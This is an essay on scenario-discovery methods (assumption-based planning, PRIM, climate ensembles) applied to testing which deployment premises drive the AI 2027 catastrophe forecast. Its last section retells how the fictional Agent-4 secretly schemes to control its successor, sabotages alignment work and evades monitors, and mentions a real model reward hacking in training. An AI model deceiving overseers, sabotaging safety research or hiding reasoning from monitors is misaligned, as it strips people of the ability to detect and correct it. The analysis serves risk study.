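# Testing which AI catastrophe scenario conclusions depend on how the AI is deployed

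## Catastrophe scenarios and the deployment assumptions inside them

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how developing advanced AI could lead to mass death, or to people permanently losing control of the systems they built. Some scenarios are arguments about a page long. Others are narrative forecasts, which are dated, step-by-step stories of one possible future that their authors present as a prediction or at least as plausible. The best-known example is probably *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems take control of the world from humans in one of the story's two endings.

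An AI catastrophe scenario includes many assumptions about deployment, such as how many companies are competing, whether thousands of copies of the model work together or never interact, and whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning. Changing one of these assumptions may or may not change the ending. Nobody appears to have published a study that varies them systematically for such a scenario, though several people have rewritten or compared scenarios by hand.

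### Narrative forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", which sets the story apart from fiction and advocacy. Kokotajlo, the lead author, told Lawfare that it was the future that seemed most likely to the team, and that the real one would probably differ in many ways.

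In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, co-author Eli Lifland said that making a statement more specific gives people something to examine and dispute, but also makes it less likely to be true. For instance, the story specifies exactly what goals its AI systems end up with, and Lifland recalled giving that answer a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

A writer also can't avoid this problem by choosing the likeliest event at every step. Lifland gave the example of a world where something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A story that always picks the likelier option contains no extraordinary months, but over three years the chance of at least one is about two in three if the months are independent. So a good narrative forecast will contain details that its authors think improbable, and pointing out one of them does little by itself to discredit the forecast.

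A scenario's conclusion is the outcome that people use the scenario to argue for, such as humans losing control of AI. Its premises are the assumptions it makes along the way, each of which the writer could have chosen differently. A wrong premise undermines the conclusion only if the conclusion depends on it.

Futurists knew long before AI that a scenario covers only the futures its writer chooses to describe. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) say that narratives are unmatched at helping people imagine a future unlike the present, but usually get many important details wrong. Their example is Herman Kahn, whose 1976 book on the next two centuries left readers uninformed about the plausible paths he lacked the time or inclination to describe. Kokotajlo similarly conceded to Lawfare that, with infinite time, the team would have portrayed a whole range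 of futures.

### Six questions about deployment

Among a scenario's premises are those about deployment architecture, meaning how AI systems are run and connected. Six questions cover most of it.

- How many developers are near the front? In *AI 2027* OpenBrain's rivals trail it by three to nine months. Another story could have three companies finish comparable models within weeks of each other.
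- How many copies of the model run at once? A trained model is a file, so a company with enough chips can run one copy for a single engineer or ten thousand for a whole research department.
- Do the copies share memory or messages? Two copies that answer two customers may have no connection at all. Two copies on one software project may read and write the same notes.
- Can people read the model's reasoning? A model may work through a problem in English sentences that a supervisor can check, or it may carry its intermediate results forward as long lists of numbers.
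- Does the developer keep the model in-house or release it? OpenBrain uses its Agent-1 model for its own research, and releases it only once competitors' public models have matched the older Agent-0.
- Who holds the weights? These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them and enough computing power can run it. OpenBrain keeps its weights on a secure server as a multi-terabyte file, which Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal. The developer of an open-weights model lets anyone download the file.

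The answers affect one another, so changing one may require changing others. Lifland told AXRP that a closer race between companies would probably shrink the gap between what a developer has in-house and what the public can see. Stealing a leading developer's weights would put another developer near the front overnight. The *AI 2027* team ran into this problem. They gave OpenBrain a clear lead because OpenAI seemed to have one in early 2024, when drafting began. By publication the team suspected that the race would be tighter, but they kept the lead because changing it would have had "ripple effects throughout the whole scenario". Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. The lead was a sensible assumption at first, but the evidence for it has since weakened, which is a good reason to ask how much of the scenario depends on it.

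These premises are distinct from three other kinds, which concern what the AI wants, what it can do, and when it arrives. In a report on loss of control for the research group Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between "intrinsic" factors, which are a system's capabilities and propensities, and "extrinsic" ones, which are the setting and purpose of its use, the resources it can reach, and the actions its operators authorise. They concentrate on extrinsic factors because researchers understand the intrinsic ones poorly, while an operator can restrict a system's permissions today. Their list describes the surroundings of a given system, whereas the six questions describe a whole population of systems and owners, but the same motive applies because people choose how AI is deployed and can choose differently.

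Some deployment assumptions are hard to separate from assumptions about the model itself. Whether a model reasons in readable text depends partly on how its developer trained it, and a more capable model may need fewer copies to do the same work. The scenario's date is easier to separate, at least on paper, and much of the public argument has been about it. Lifland said that the title *AI 2027* helped to fix readers' attention on the year, more than the team had expected. Delaying the whole story by three years need not change its ending. The ending might change if rivals used that time to catch up, but the cause would then be the change in deployment, not the date itself.

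### Load-bearing assumptions

Around 1990, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, were helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. They started from an existing plan and identified its assumptions, whereas the usual method was to extrapolate trends to a most likely world and plan for that. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. Dewar and colleagues count an assumption as important if the organisation would have to act or plan very differently should the assumption prove false.

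This is an odd sense of "important", as they admit. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing to do so. But that assumption fails the test, because the Army would operate the same way if it had to fight alone. The Army also assumed that American long-range weapons would work well in battle. That assumption passes, because the concept would be in serious trouble if the weapons did not.

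The team found 23 assumptions under the Army's concept. Fifteen were explicit in the documents and eight were implicit. Among the examples the team printed, only implicit ones turned out to be arguably important. This is only one case, but it suggests that anyone who reads a scenario by checking its declared assumptions may miss important ones.

Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing" and illustrated the term with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the other person is free that evening is load-bearing, since there is no dinner without them. Whether it is vulnerable is a separate question. It is vulnerable if this is a first date, and fairly safe if it is a spouse's birthday. Dewar and colleagues call an assumption vulnerable if some plausible event would make it fail within the period the plan covers. They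 insist that analysts ask what could happen, and warn them against predicting what will.

Applied to stories instead of plans, a load-bearing premise is one that would change the conclusion if it were changed. Identifying one therefore requires specifying the conclusion first. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. Lifland told AXRP that many of the authors put the chance of a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) killing all humans at close to 50%, and that he is now below that. Whether the AI has any reason to spare people matters a great deal if the conclusion is human extinction, but not if it is loss of control, because humans lose control well before anyone dies.

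Dewar and colleagues also suggest exploring a failed assumption by inventing a plausible world in which it has failed and working out what follows. Applied to a scenario, this is a one-at-a-time test, which changes a single premise and holds the others fixed. The *AI 2027* team did something close to this by accident. They tried to write a hopeful ending that would hold up even if making the AI safe took longer than a two- or three-month slowdown, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic to them. Their published hopeful ending therefore depends on a quick technical fix. Their failure to imagine an alternative is weak evidence that none exists, but it did reveal that the ending depends on this premise.

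### Needed in the story, needed everywhere, or enough

"The scenario depends on X" can mean several things, which people often confuse when they argue about AI scenarios. For example, in the story, the theft of OpenBrain's weights leaves China only months behind when a committee of company and government people must decide whether to slow down over signs of misalignment. Someone who thinks the theft matters could be making any of the claims in this table.

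| Claim about the theft | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in this story | Without the theft, and with all else equal, the story no longer reaches its ending | A version without the theft that still gets there |
| Needed in every route | People never lose control of AI unless someone steals weights | One plausible path to loss of control with no theft |
| Enough by itself | A theft leads to loss of control whatever else happens | One plausible case with a theft in which people keep control |

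The claim about this story is reasonable, because the committee has less reason to hurry when China is far behind. The claim about every route is much stronger and almost certainly false, since a close race between American companies could create the same pressure to hurry. Lifland pointed out that such companies would not trust one another either. The story itself contradicts the claim that a theft is enough, because its hopeful ending branches off after the theft, and in that ending the American AI systems turn out to be aligned, meaning they have the goals people intended.

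A single well-made story can thus refute either of the two general claims, but it cannot establish either one. Because the writer decides what happens, the strength of a fictional counterexample depends on how plausible the story is.

Stix and colleagues describe a clearer case of a factor that is necessary but not sufficient. This is a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control. They argue that a catalyst must still set off the event, and that it can be misalignment or a malfunction in a system with no hostile goals. If they are right, misalignment is necessary in many scenarios but not all.

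Testing one premise at a time can make important premises look irrelevant. Suppose a story contains both a theft and a close domestic race, and either would be enough to make the committee press on. Removing just one leaves the ending unchanged, so neither seems to matter, although removing both would change the ending. Detecting this requires testing combinations, and their number grows quickly. Six yes-or-no premises make 64 versions of a story, of which the original and the six single changes cover seven.

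### Deep uncertainty

It is hard to give each premise of an AI catastrophe scenario a probability that others would accept, because the subject is one of deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value to place on different outcomes. Lempert (2017) gives the next fifty years of energy and transport as an example in *Scenarios Emergent!*.

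*AI 2027* had a quantitative model of how fast AI progress would accelerate, and people could criticise its parameters. It had no comparable model of whether the AI would turn out aligned. Lifland told AXRP that he had since tried a very simple one, in which the chance of success depended on the computing power used for alignment and on how well a company's leaders make decisions. He thought the deeper problem was that there was no good framework for deriving such a probability.

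A premise can still matter a great deal when nobody can say how likely it is. Write C for the conclusion and p for the premise. Then

P(C) = P(C | p) × P(p) + P(C | not p) × (1 − P(p)),

where P(C | p) is the probability of the conclusion if the premise holds. How much the premise matters is the gap between P(C | p) and P(C | not p), and P(p) does not enter into that gap. Suppose, purely for illustration, that loss of control has a 60% chance if one company leads and a 20% chance if several are level. Someone who is 90% sure of a single leader arrives at 56% overall, and someone who gives it 30% arrives at 32%. If both conditional figures were 40%, the two could disagree about the race for ever and still agree about the danger.

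Under deep uncertainty, the conditional probabilities are disputed too, so the formula can't produce a reliable total. It can still be used to check how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion, which Lempert and colleagues recommend asking of any analysis that uses probabilities. With the invented numbers above, loss of control becomes more likely than not once the chance of a single leader passes 75%. Given those numbers, two people who put that chance at 80% and 95% would agree that loss of control is more likely than not, but someone who put it at 60% would disagree with them.

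Lempert and colleagues also think that subjective probabilities represent human knowledge poorly when many uncertainties depend on one another, as the answers to the six deployment questions do. They think these probabilities are more useful late in an analysis, after it has narrowed the important uncertainties to a few. Scenario discovery does this narrowing by searching the results of many model runs for simple combinations of assumptions that lead to a given outcome.

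## How scenario discovery works: the climate and energy cases

Scenario discovery grew out of an argument about how unreliable models can be useful. In April 1982, a British task force began a two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had just occupied. During the voyage, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who believed in combat simulations to predict how the war would go. The believers declined, saying their models were for "insight". The sceptics wondered how useful insight could be from models whose predictions nobody trusted.

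In 1993, Steven Bankes divided computer models into two kinds. A consolidative model combines everything known about a system and, once validated, can be used in place of the real system. An exploratory model shows what follows from a set of assumptions, without favoring any set. Exploratory modeling means running an exploratory model under many combinations of assumptions. Bankes had in mind problems where nobody can validate a single model because data are missing, theories compete or the future is too uncertain. Each run gives an if-then statement, and the useful information comes from the pattern across hundreds or thousands of runs.

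### Running the analysis backward

Robert Lempert and others at RAND built a planning method called Robust Decision Making around this idea. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe it as running the usual analysis "backward". Planners start with a plan rather than a prediction, run a model of it under many sets of assumptions, and look for the conditions that separate the futures in which it works from those in which it fails. They then revise the plan, aiming for one that does well against its alternatives over a wide range of futures. Scenario discovery is the step that finds the separating conditions. Like Dewar's method, it looks for load-bearing assumptions, but the analyst doesn't have to guess them beforehand.

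In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Southern California water wholesaler, wrote a long-range plan that left out climate change. RAND ran a model of the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions about climate, imported water, conservation and the agency's own performance. The agency counted a run as a failure if the total cost was at least 20% above the original best estimate, and about 120 runs failed.

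A combination of three of the six uncertain inputs accounted for the high costs. Precipitation had to fall by at least 10%, the amount of it soaking into the region's aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to hurt imports more than expected. The plan did badly only if all three happened, so testing the inputs one at a time would have found little wrong with it. A fairly cheap remedy was for the agency to compare projected supply with demand every five years and act when the gap grew too large, which reduced the number of failures to about 30.

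### From uncertain inputs to marked runs

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the method in a 2010 article, *Thinking Inside the Box*. They studied a proposal that the United States should get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, to find the conditions under which it would become unacceptably expensive. Later researchers have reused the article's data to teach scenario discovery and to test new algorithms.

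*Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions* (Lempert, 2008) describes the simulation that Bryant and Lempert used. It balances supply and demand in the electricity and vehicle-fuel markets, which draw on the same biomass (crops and other plant material). The model calculates the cost of renewable energy, substitutes renewable energy for fossil fuel, and recalculates prices and then demand. The US Energy Information Administration had already produced a single estimate for the fuel market, an extra $68 billion of spending on a baseline of $496 billion. Bryant and Lempert replaced it with a five-step analysis.

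1. They chose uncertain inputs and gave each a range. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, list nine. Among them are the supply of cheap biomass (450 to 1,000 million tons), the price of the fallback biomass that producers need once the cheap kind runs out ($90 to $200 a ton), and the elasticity of transport demand (−0.2 to −0.8). An elasticity of −0.2 means that a 10% price rise cuts consumption by about 2%.
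2. They sampled combinations. Ten values of each of nine inputs would make a billion combinations, so they used a Latin hypercube. This design splits every input's range into as many equal intervals as there are runs, and draws one value from each interval. It spreads the runs evenly along every input at once.
3. They ran the model on each combination, 882 in all.
4. They marked the runs with the outcome of interest, which here was high cost. There were 89 of these, about a tenth of the total.
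5. They searched for a simple description of the marked runs.

The fourth step requires judgement because somebody has to decide what counts as failure. A different threshold would mark different runs as failures and might lead to a different description.

### Peeling away slices

Most analysts search with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM looks for a box, a set of limits on some of the inputs, such as "cheap biomass below 750 million tons and fallback price above $150". With two inputs, the box is a rectangle on a scatter plot. With nine, it is harder to draw but can still be written as a list of limits.

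The algorithm starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly peels off a slice. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen illustrate this with 110 runs, of which 30 are of interest. Each run has two inputs, a category (a, b or c) and a number between 0 and 2. The first cut can remove one of five slices: all the runs in category a, all those in b, all those in c, or a thin slice from the top or bottom of the numerical range. The algorithm tries all five, makes the best cut, and starts again from the smaller box.

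"Best" can have several meanings. The simplest rule takes whichever cut leaves the highest share of interesting runs. In the example that removes a whole category, and five of the 30 interesting runs go with it. Another rule, which Friedman and Fisher suggested, takes account of how much data each cut uses up:

score of a cut = (share of interesting runs after the cut − share before it) ÷ number of runs removed.

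With this rule the algorithm takes a thin slice instead. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found practically no difference between the rules on the biofuel data, where all the inputs are numbers. But the second rule gave better boxes on 20,000 runs of a European energy model whose inputs include both numbers and categories. This matters when most inputs are categories, such as whether a developer releases its model.

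The method is "patient" because each slice is small, so one bad cut does limited damage. After peeling, the algorithm tries pasting slices back on in case it cut too far. The main alternative, Classification and Regression Trees (CART), splits the data in two at whatever point gives the largest immediate improvement, then splits the pieces. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) notes that CART needs no supervision but typically makes so many splits that the result is harder to interpret.

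### Coverage and density

PRIM produces a whole series of boxes, each smaller than the last, and the analyst has to choose one. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, gives two measures to help:

coverage = runs with the outcome inside the box ÷ all runs with the outcome

density = runs with the outcome inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box.

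Coverage and density correspond to two of the claims people make about a premise. A box defined by a premise has 100% coverage if every route to the outcome needs that premise, and 100% density if the premise is enough by itself to produce the outcome. Most boxes reach 100% on neither. Among the runs sampled, coverage measures how close a description comes to being necessary, and density measures how close it comes to being sufficient.

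Peeling can't increase coverage, because a cut can remove runs with the outcome but never add them. It increases density whenever the slice removed contains a lower share of such runs than the box did. The first cuts often lose little coverage, since they remove regions where the outcome rarely occurs. Near the edge of the region where the outcome is common, runs with and without it are mixed together, so removing those without it also removes some with it.

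The EMA Workbench software tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the search on Bryant and Lempert's data. Its figures differ slightly from those in the 2010 article because the software works a little differently, but the conclusions are the same. The run counts in this table are calculated from the tutorial's percentages.

| Box | Inputs restricted | Runs inside | High-cost runs inside | Coverage | Density |
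|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0 | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Three limits | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| Four limits | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Where the algorithm stopped | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

Without intervention, the algorithm kept narrowing the box until every run in it was expensive. By then the box left out almost half the expensive runs and needed six limits to define. Bryant treats ease of interpretation as a third measure, which gets worse as the number of boxes and restricted inputs grows. There is no general formula for balancing the three measures, according to Bryant, and Bryant and Lempert chose a box with four limits.

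In the tutorial's version, those limits are a supply of cheap biomass below about 756 million tons, a fallback price above $150 a ton, a demand elasticity between −0.2 and −0.42, and a biofuel production cost above about $73 per unit. So the policy gets expensive when cheap plant material is scarce, the replacement is costly, and drivers keep buying fuel anyway. The production-cost limit narrows the box very little, since it excludes only the bottom of the sampled range of $67 to $134.

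### Guarding against accidental patterns

An algorithm that searches nine inputs for a pattern will usually find one, even in noise, so the tutorial applies two checks. The first, resampling, repeats the search on random samples of the runs and counts how often each input reappears. In ten repeats, biomass supply, fallback price and demand elasticity appeared every time, and production cost appeared nine times. Two other inputs appeared twice each, and the remaining three never appeared.

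The second check measures what each limit contributes. Without the production-cost limit, the box holds 95 runs, of which 68 (72%) are expensive. With it, the box holds 87 runs, of which 67 (77%) are expensive. If the limit were irrelevant and each of the 87 runs had a 72% chance of being expensive, there would be a 16% chance of getting 67 or more expensive runs. Luck could therefore explain the improvement, so the tutorial drops this limit and keeps the other three. For each of those, the corresponding probability is below one in 100,000.

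It's a little surprising that production cost passes the first check so easily but fails the second. The algorithm reliably picks it, but picking it hardly improves the box. In the slides, Bryant calls the second check only "quasi" statistical, which seems right, because the algorithm chose each limit for its performance on the same data the analyst uses to test it.

Neither check helps with the 21 expensive runs outside the box, almost a quarter of the 89 expensive runs. The tutorial searched for a second box among the remaining runs and found nothing good enough to keep, so the reasons those futures are expensive have no simple description, at least as a box. CART gives a partial cross-check on the same data. Its best group restricts only demand elasticity and fallback price, two of the box's three inputs, and captures 54 of the 89 expensive runs at a density of 64%.

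PRIM also has weaknesses that more data may not fix. It improves its box one step at a time, so it can get stuck where every small step makes things worse even though a better box exists elsewhere, as Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) point out in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*. They suggest running it many times on random selections of inputs and combining the results, which they found less prone to fitting noise. A box also limits each input separately, so if bad outcomes depend on the ratio of two inputs, the region where they occur is slanted and a box fits it badly. Ter Horst and colleagues tried an algorithm that can make slanted cuts, but it did no better overall than PRIM and CART.

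### Five storylines against 33,750 runs

Climate research is a closer parallel to testing a narrative, because its scenarios began as stories. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five accounts of how societies might develop over this century. Their creators arranged them by how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to warming. Four cover the combinations of high and low difficulty, and the fifth is in the middle. SSP3, for example, has a population of 12.7 billion by 2100, poor countries that stay poor, and farms whose yields barely improve. SSP5 has a smaller and much richer population, heavy use of fossil fuels, and advanced farming.

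Each storyline fixes many assumptions together. In *Large Ensemble Analytic Framework for Consequence-Driven Discovery of Climate Change Scenarios*, Lamontagne and colleagues (2018) varied these assumptions separately to see what fixing them together had hidden. They sorted the assumptions into six groups: population and income, energy demand, farming and land use, fossil fuel costs, low-carbon energy costs, and carbon capture. The first four groups have five settings each, one per storyline, and the last two have three and two. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 3,750 combinations, including the five original storylines. They ran each combination through GCAM, a global model of energy, land and the economy, under nine carbon-price policies. The model found a solution for 33,126 of the 33,750 runs.

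They first looked at runs where warming pressure in 2100 was close to 4.5 watts per square metre, a standard mid-range level in climate studies. All of the 100 most expensive runs used SSP3's population and income assumptions, and 96 used its farming assumptions. The storylines worked in this case, since anyone worried about cost would have looked at SSP3 first.

At 6.0 watts per square metre, the most expensive group contained 163 runs, all of which combined SSP5's population and income with SSP3's farming. None of the five storylines has that combination. As people get richer they eat more meat, and if yields stay low, farmers must clear a great deal of land, which releases carbon. In SSP5 as written, better farming technology spreads along with the wealth, so the problem never gets as bad.

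The storylines also concealed an assumption whose effect can reverse. Persistent poverty in Africa leads to less warming if there is no carbon price, because it keeps energy use down. With a carbon price, however, continued poverty and fast population growth are associated with some of the most expensive outcomes. The SSP framework labels such assumptions "high challenge" or "low challenge" in advance, which doesn't work when the right label depends on policy.

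A sceptic could object that rich countries with stagnant farms are an artificial combination, which the storyline writers left out because it makes little sense. Lamontagne and colleagues accept that some of their worlds are unlikely, but answer that plausibility is easier to judge after finding out which combinations matter, since no group of experts could assign credible probabilities to thousands of them beforehand. That seems right in this case, because the runs at least gave people a specific combination to argue about, which they would not have had otherwise.

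An outcome can also have several different causes. Among runs that reached 6.0 watts with no carbon price, 80% had SSP1's low energy demand, and the other 20% all had SSP1's advanced farming. Rozenberg and colleagues (2014) had met the same difficulty in a study of 286 runs from another model. They sorted the runs by which SSP each most resembled and used PRIM to find what drove each group. When Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen reanalysed those data, their box for SSP4 captured almost every run in the group, but their box for SSP2 captured only 13 of 28, so the other 15 had come about in some other way. Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer (2016), in *The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios*, used a method that looks for several distinct groups behind one outcome, and concluded that each SSP should have several scenarios.

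### How much depends on the ranges

Coverage and density are shares of the runs, so they depend on the ranges the analyst picked. If Bryant and Lempert had assumed at least 760 million tons of cheap biomass, they would never have sampled the region containing 68 of their 89 high-cost runs, and biomass supply would have looked unimportant. The runs were also spread evenly over ranges whose values nobody claimed were equally likely, so the fact that 10% of runs had high costs does not mean there is a 10% chance of high costs.

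A fixed assumption is the extreme case of a narrow range. In 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues recount that RAND varied that payment from 0% to 100% of losses, along with 16 other inputs, over thousands of runs, and found that the programme saved taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions. The payment was one of the two inputs that mattered most, and at almost any level above zero, both agencies would have reached a different answer.

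So analysts have good reason to choose wide ranges and to vary whatever they can. This takes a lot of work, and a large number of runs doesn't guarantee success. JGCRI's *Experimental Design*, a guide to scenario discovery with GCAM, describes building the set of runs as typically the hardest part, and doesn't say how many runs would be enough. Lamontagne and colleagues had 33,750 runs, but took all their social and economic settings from the five storylines, so they could find new combinations of those settings but no population path that the original writers hadn't considered. Wessel, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Large ensemble exploration of global energy transitions under national emissions pledges*, later added countries' emissions pledges and differences between institutions, which they thought earlier large sets of runs had not combined in this way.

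Wide ranges bring in far-fetched combinations, which distort the shares in the other direction. Analysts can partly correct for this by assigning probabilities after the search. In the biofuel data, 72% of runs inside the box with three limits are expensive, compared with about 3% outside it. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that all three conditions hold together would therefore put the overall chance of high costs at about 37%. Their estimate for the three conditions would have to exceed about 69% for high costs to be more likely than not. This method lets people debate one probability instead of nine ranges, although the result still depends partly on the ranges because runs within each region are treated as equally likely.

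### When the model itself is wrong

Sampling more widely can't fix errors or omissions in a model's equations, because every run uses the same ones. Lempert acknowledges two gaps in the energy model in his slides. It models only the year 2025, not the years leading up to it, and it leaves out incentives to develop new technology. The second gap could affect the main result, because a high price for fallback biomass might push companies to invent a cheaper substitute, and some of the expensive runs would then no longer be expensive.

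Defenders of the method answer that an exploratory model doesn't have to predict anything. This is a good reply to the complaint that the inputs are guesses, but a weaker one when the complaint is about the equations. The results are if-then statements, and when an equation is faulty, the "then" may not follow from the "if".

A better answer is to vary the model structure too, as Marangoni and colleagues did for the SSPs when they varied five types of assumption across six climate-economy models. A finding that holds across models is less likely to come from one team's equations, though models built by people with the same training may share blind spots.

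Analysts can also require a model to reproduce the past. In a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, Robalino and Lempert (2000) used a model with thirty uncertain inputs and kept only versions that matched fifty years of economic growth and energy use. Even so, the 1,611 versions they assembled differed by up to a factor of ten in their projected emissions for the middle of this century. Analysts can hardly check a model this way for something with no precedent, such as people losing control of AI.

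## AI 2027: one leading company and thousands of connected copies

*AI 2027* has two endings that branch from the same vote, and its authors explain many of their choices in boxes and footnotes. A reader can use these to work out roughly how each deployment premise affects the plot, but can't run the scenario thousands of times under different assumptions, because it has no equation linking how people deploy AI to whether they keep control of it. For one premise, the authors state what they would expect if it were false.

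### The plot up to the vote

OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. In January 2027, its model Agent-2 triples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms, and OpenBrain decides not to release it. A month later, China steals Agent-2's weights for DeepCent, the country's leading AI company.

In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. AI 2027 equates these to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Unlike earlier models, Agent-3 doesn't use text for its reasoning and long-term memory. By September the company has Agent-4, whose 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as a person and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

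Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks, but OpenBrain could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 ends up pursuing research progress and treating OpenBrain's rules as an obstacle. Its job includes designing a successor that follows those rules, but it secretly plans to make the successor serve Agent-4 instead.

The Agent-3 copies monitoring Agent-4 find that it does better at some alignment work when they add random noise to the model, as though it had been sabotaging that work. Probes that look for particular topics inside the network also keep detecting the topics of deception and AI takeover, even during unrelated tasks. Neither finding is proof. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo about the findings, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to decide whether the company should keep using Agent-4.

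### What the plot needs from each premise

This one committee's vote is decisive because OpenBrain is ahead of its American rivals. In July 2027 the rivals release models that are only close to matching what OpenBrain had in January. If three companies each had an Agent-4, a vote to stop using one would leave the other two running.

The lead matters even more in the hopeful ending. OpenBrain spends a month training a model weaker than the one it already has, and no American company overtakes it. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the five trailing companies' advanced AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The trailing companies' leaders cooperate and accept token payments. That would be much harder to believe of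 a company level with OpenBrain.

Because OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house, few people can object. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external release as deployment, so in May 2027 Britain still knows nothing about Agent-3. The White House waits until August to give Britain and other close allies limited access to some copies. The small group that knows about the newest models includes about ten researchers with a year or more of experience aligning very advanced AI.

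Releasing the models might not have exposed Agent-4's goals, though. OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 in July. Outside testers find that it could help amateurs make biological weapons, but millions of people use it without anyone discovering that Agent-3 is misaligned. The secrecy also makes the October leak more shocking, and public pressure is one of the reasons the committee votes to slow down in the hopeful ending.

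The hundreds of thousands of copies determine how fast events move after March. People need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work, so OpenBrain relies on AI monitors. A reviewer of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine doubts that so many copies would make research four times as fast, as they do in the story. The reviewer calculates that OpenBrain has the equivalent of 5 million high-end chips for experiments, or 25 for each copy of Agent-3. Researchers must test an idea at several increasing scales before they can trust it, and each test can take days or weeks. The reviewer would expect research to go between 1.2 and 3 times as fast with these coders, and would rather have 33,000 copies and another million chips for experiments.

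*AI 2027* allows for some of this. In its story, labour worth 1.5 million top coders (50,000 times 30) speeds up progress only fourfold. Scott Alexander, the co-author who turned the team's draft into a narrative, says in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra chips. Most said somewhat faster, so the reviewer could well be right. If so, Agent-4 would arrive later, and people would have longer to check each model. But a slower schedule doesn't by itself make Agent-4 honest or easier to understand, so the number of copies seems to affect the timing of the ending more than the outcome.

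The theft keeps DeepCent close. It was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and is two months behind when the committee meets in October, a gap that opponents of a slowdown cite. But the race ending suggests that the theft may not matter much to the decision. In November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. "Why stop when we are winning?" OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, who agrees with them. The Americans continue in October because China is close and in November because it is falling behind, so they would probably find a reason to continue with almost any lead.

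### Neuralese and shared memory

The remaining two premises concern how the copies think and how OpenBrain connects them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which passes a vector of thousands of numbers to the next. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes it out as a token. A model that needs more steps in a row than it has layers must therefore write its intermediate results as text and read them back, which means people can read them too.

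A token carries little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, choosing one conveys

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits,

about as much as a single number at the precision the authors assume. Neuralese is their name for sending the whole vector back to the early layers instead. A vector of 4,000 numbers, to pick a round size, has room for 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 bits, or nearly 4,000 times as much as a token. The authors put the gain at potentially more than 1,000 times. The price is that people can't read the vectors. OpenBrain's researchers have to ask the model to translate its own thoughts, or try to decode them with limited tools.

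According to AI 2027, no leading company was using neuralese in its best models in April 2025, although Meta researchers had published an experiment with it. AI 2027 attributes this to inefficient training. A model learning from an existing sentence can practise predicting every word at once, because all the earlier words are already there. With neuralese, it also needs the vector from the previous step, which doesn't exist until that step is finished, so it has to go through the sentence one word at a time. AI 2027 forecasts that better techniques will make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027.

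If that prediction is wrong, AI 2027 suggests that two other developments might have a similar effect. Models might learn to reason in an efficient artificial language, or companies might train the English reasoning to look nice until the models became good at passing messages that seem harmless to a monitor. The scenario therefore depends on people being unable to follow the models' reasoning, and neuralese is only one possible cause.

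*AI 2027* also considers what would happen if the AIs that automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English. It says misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". This is the closest *AI 2027* comes to a one-at-a-time test, although it gives the result without writing the alternative story. Readable reasoning had already helped in a real case, when OpenAI caught a model cheating on its training tasks partly because the model had written "let's hack" in its reasoning.

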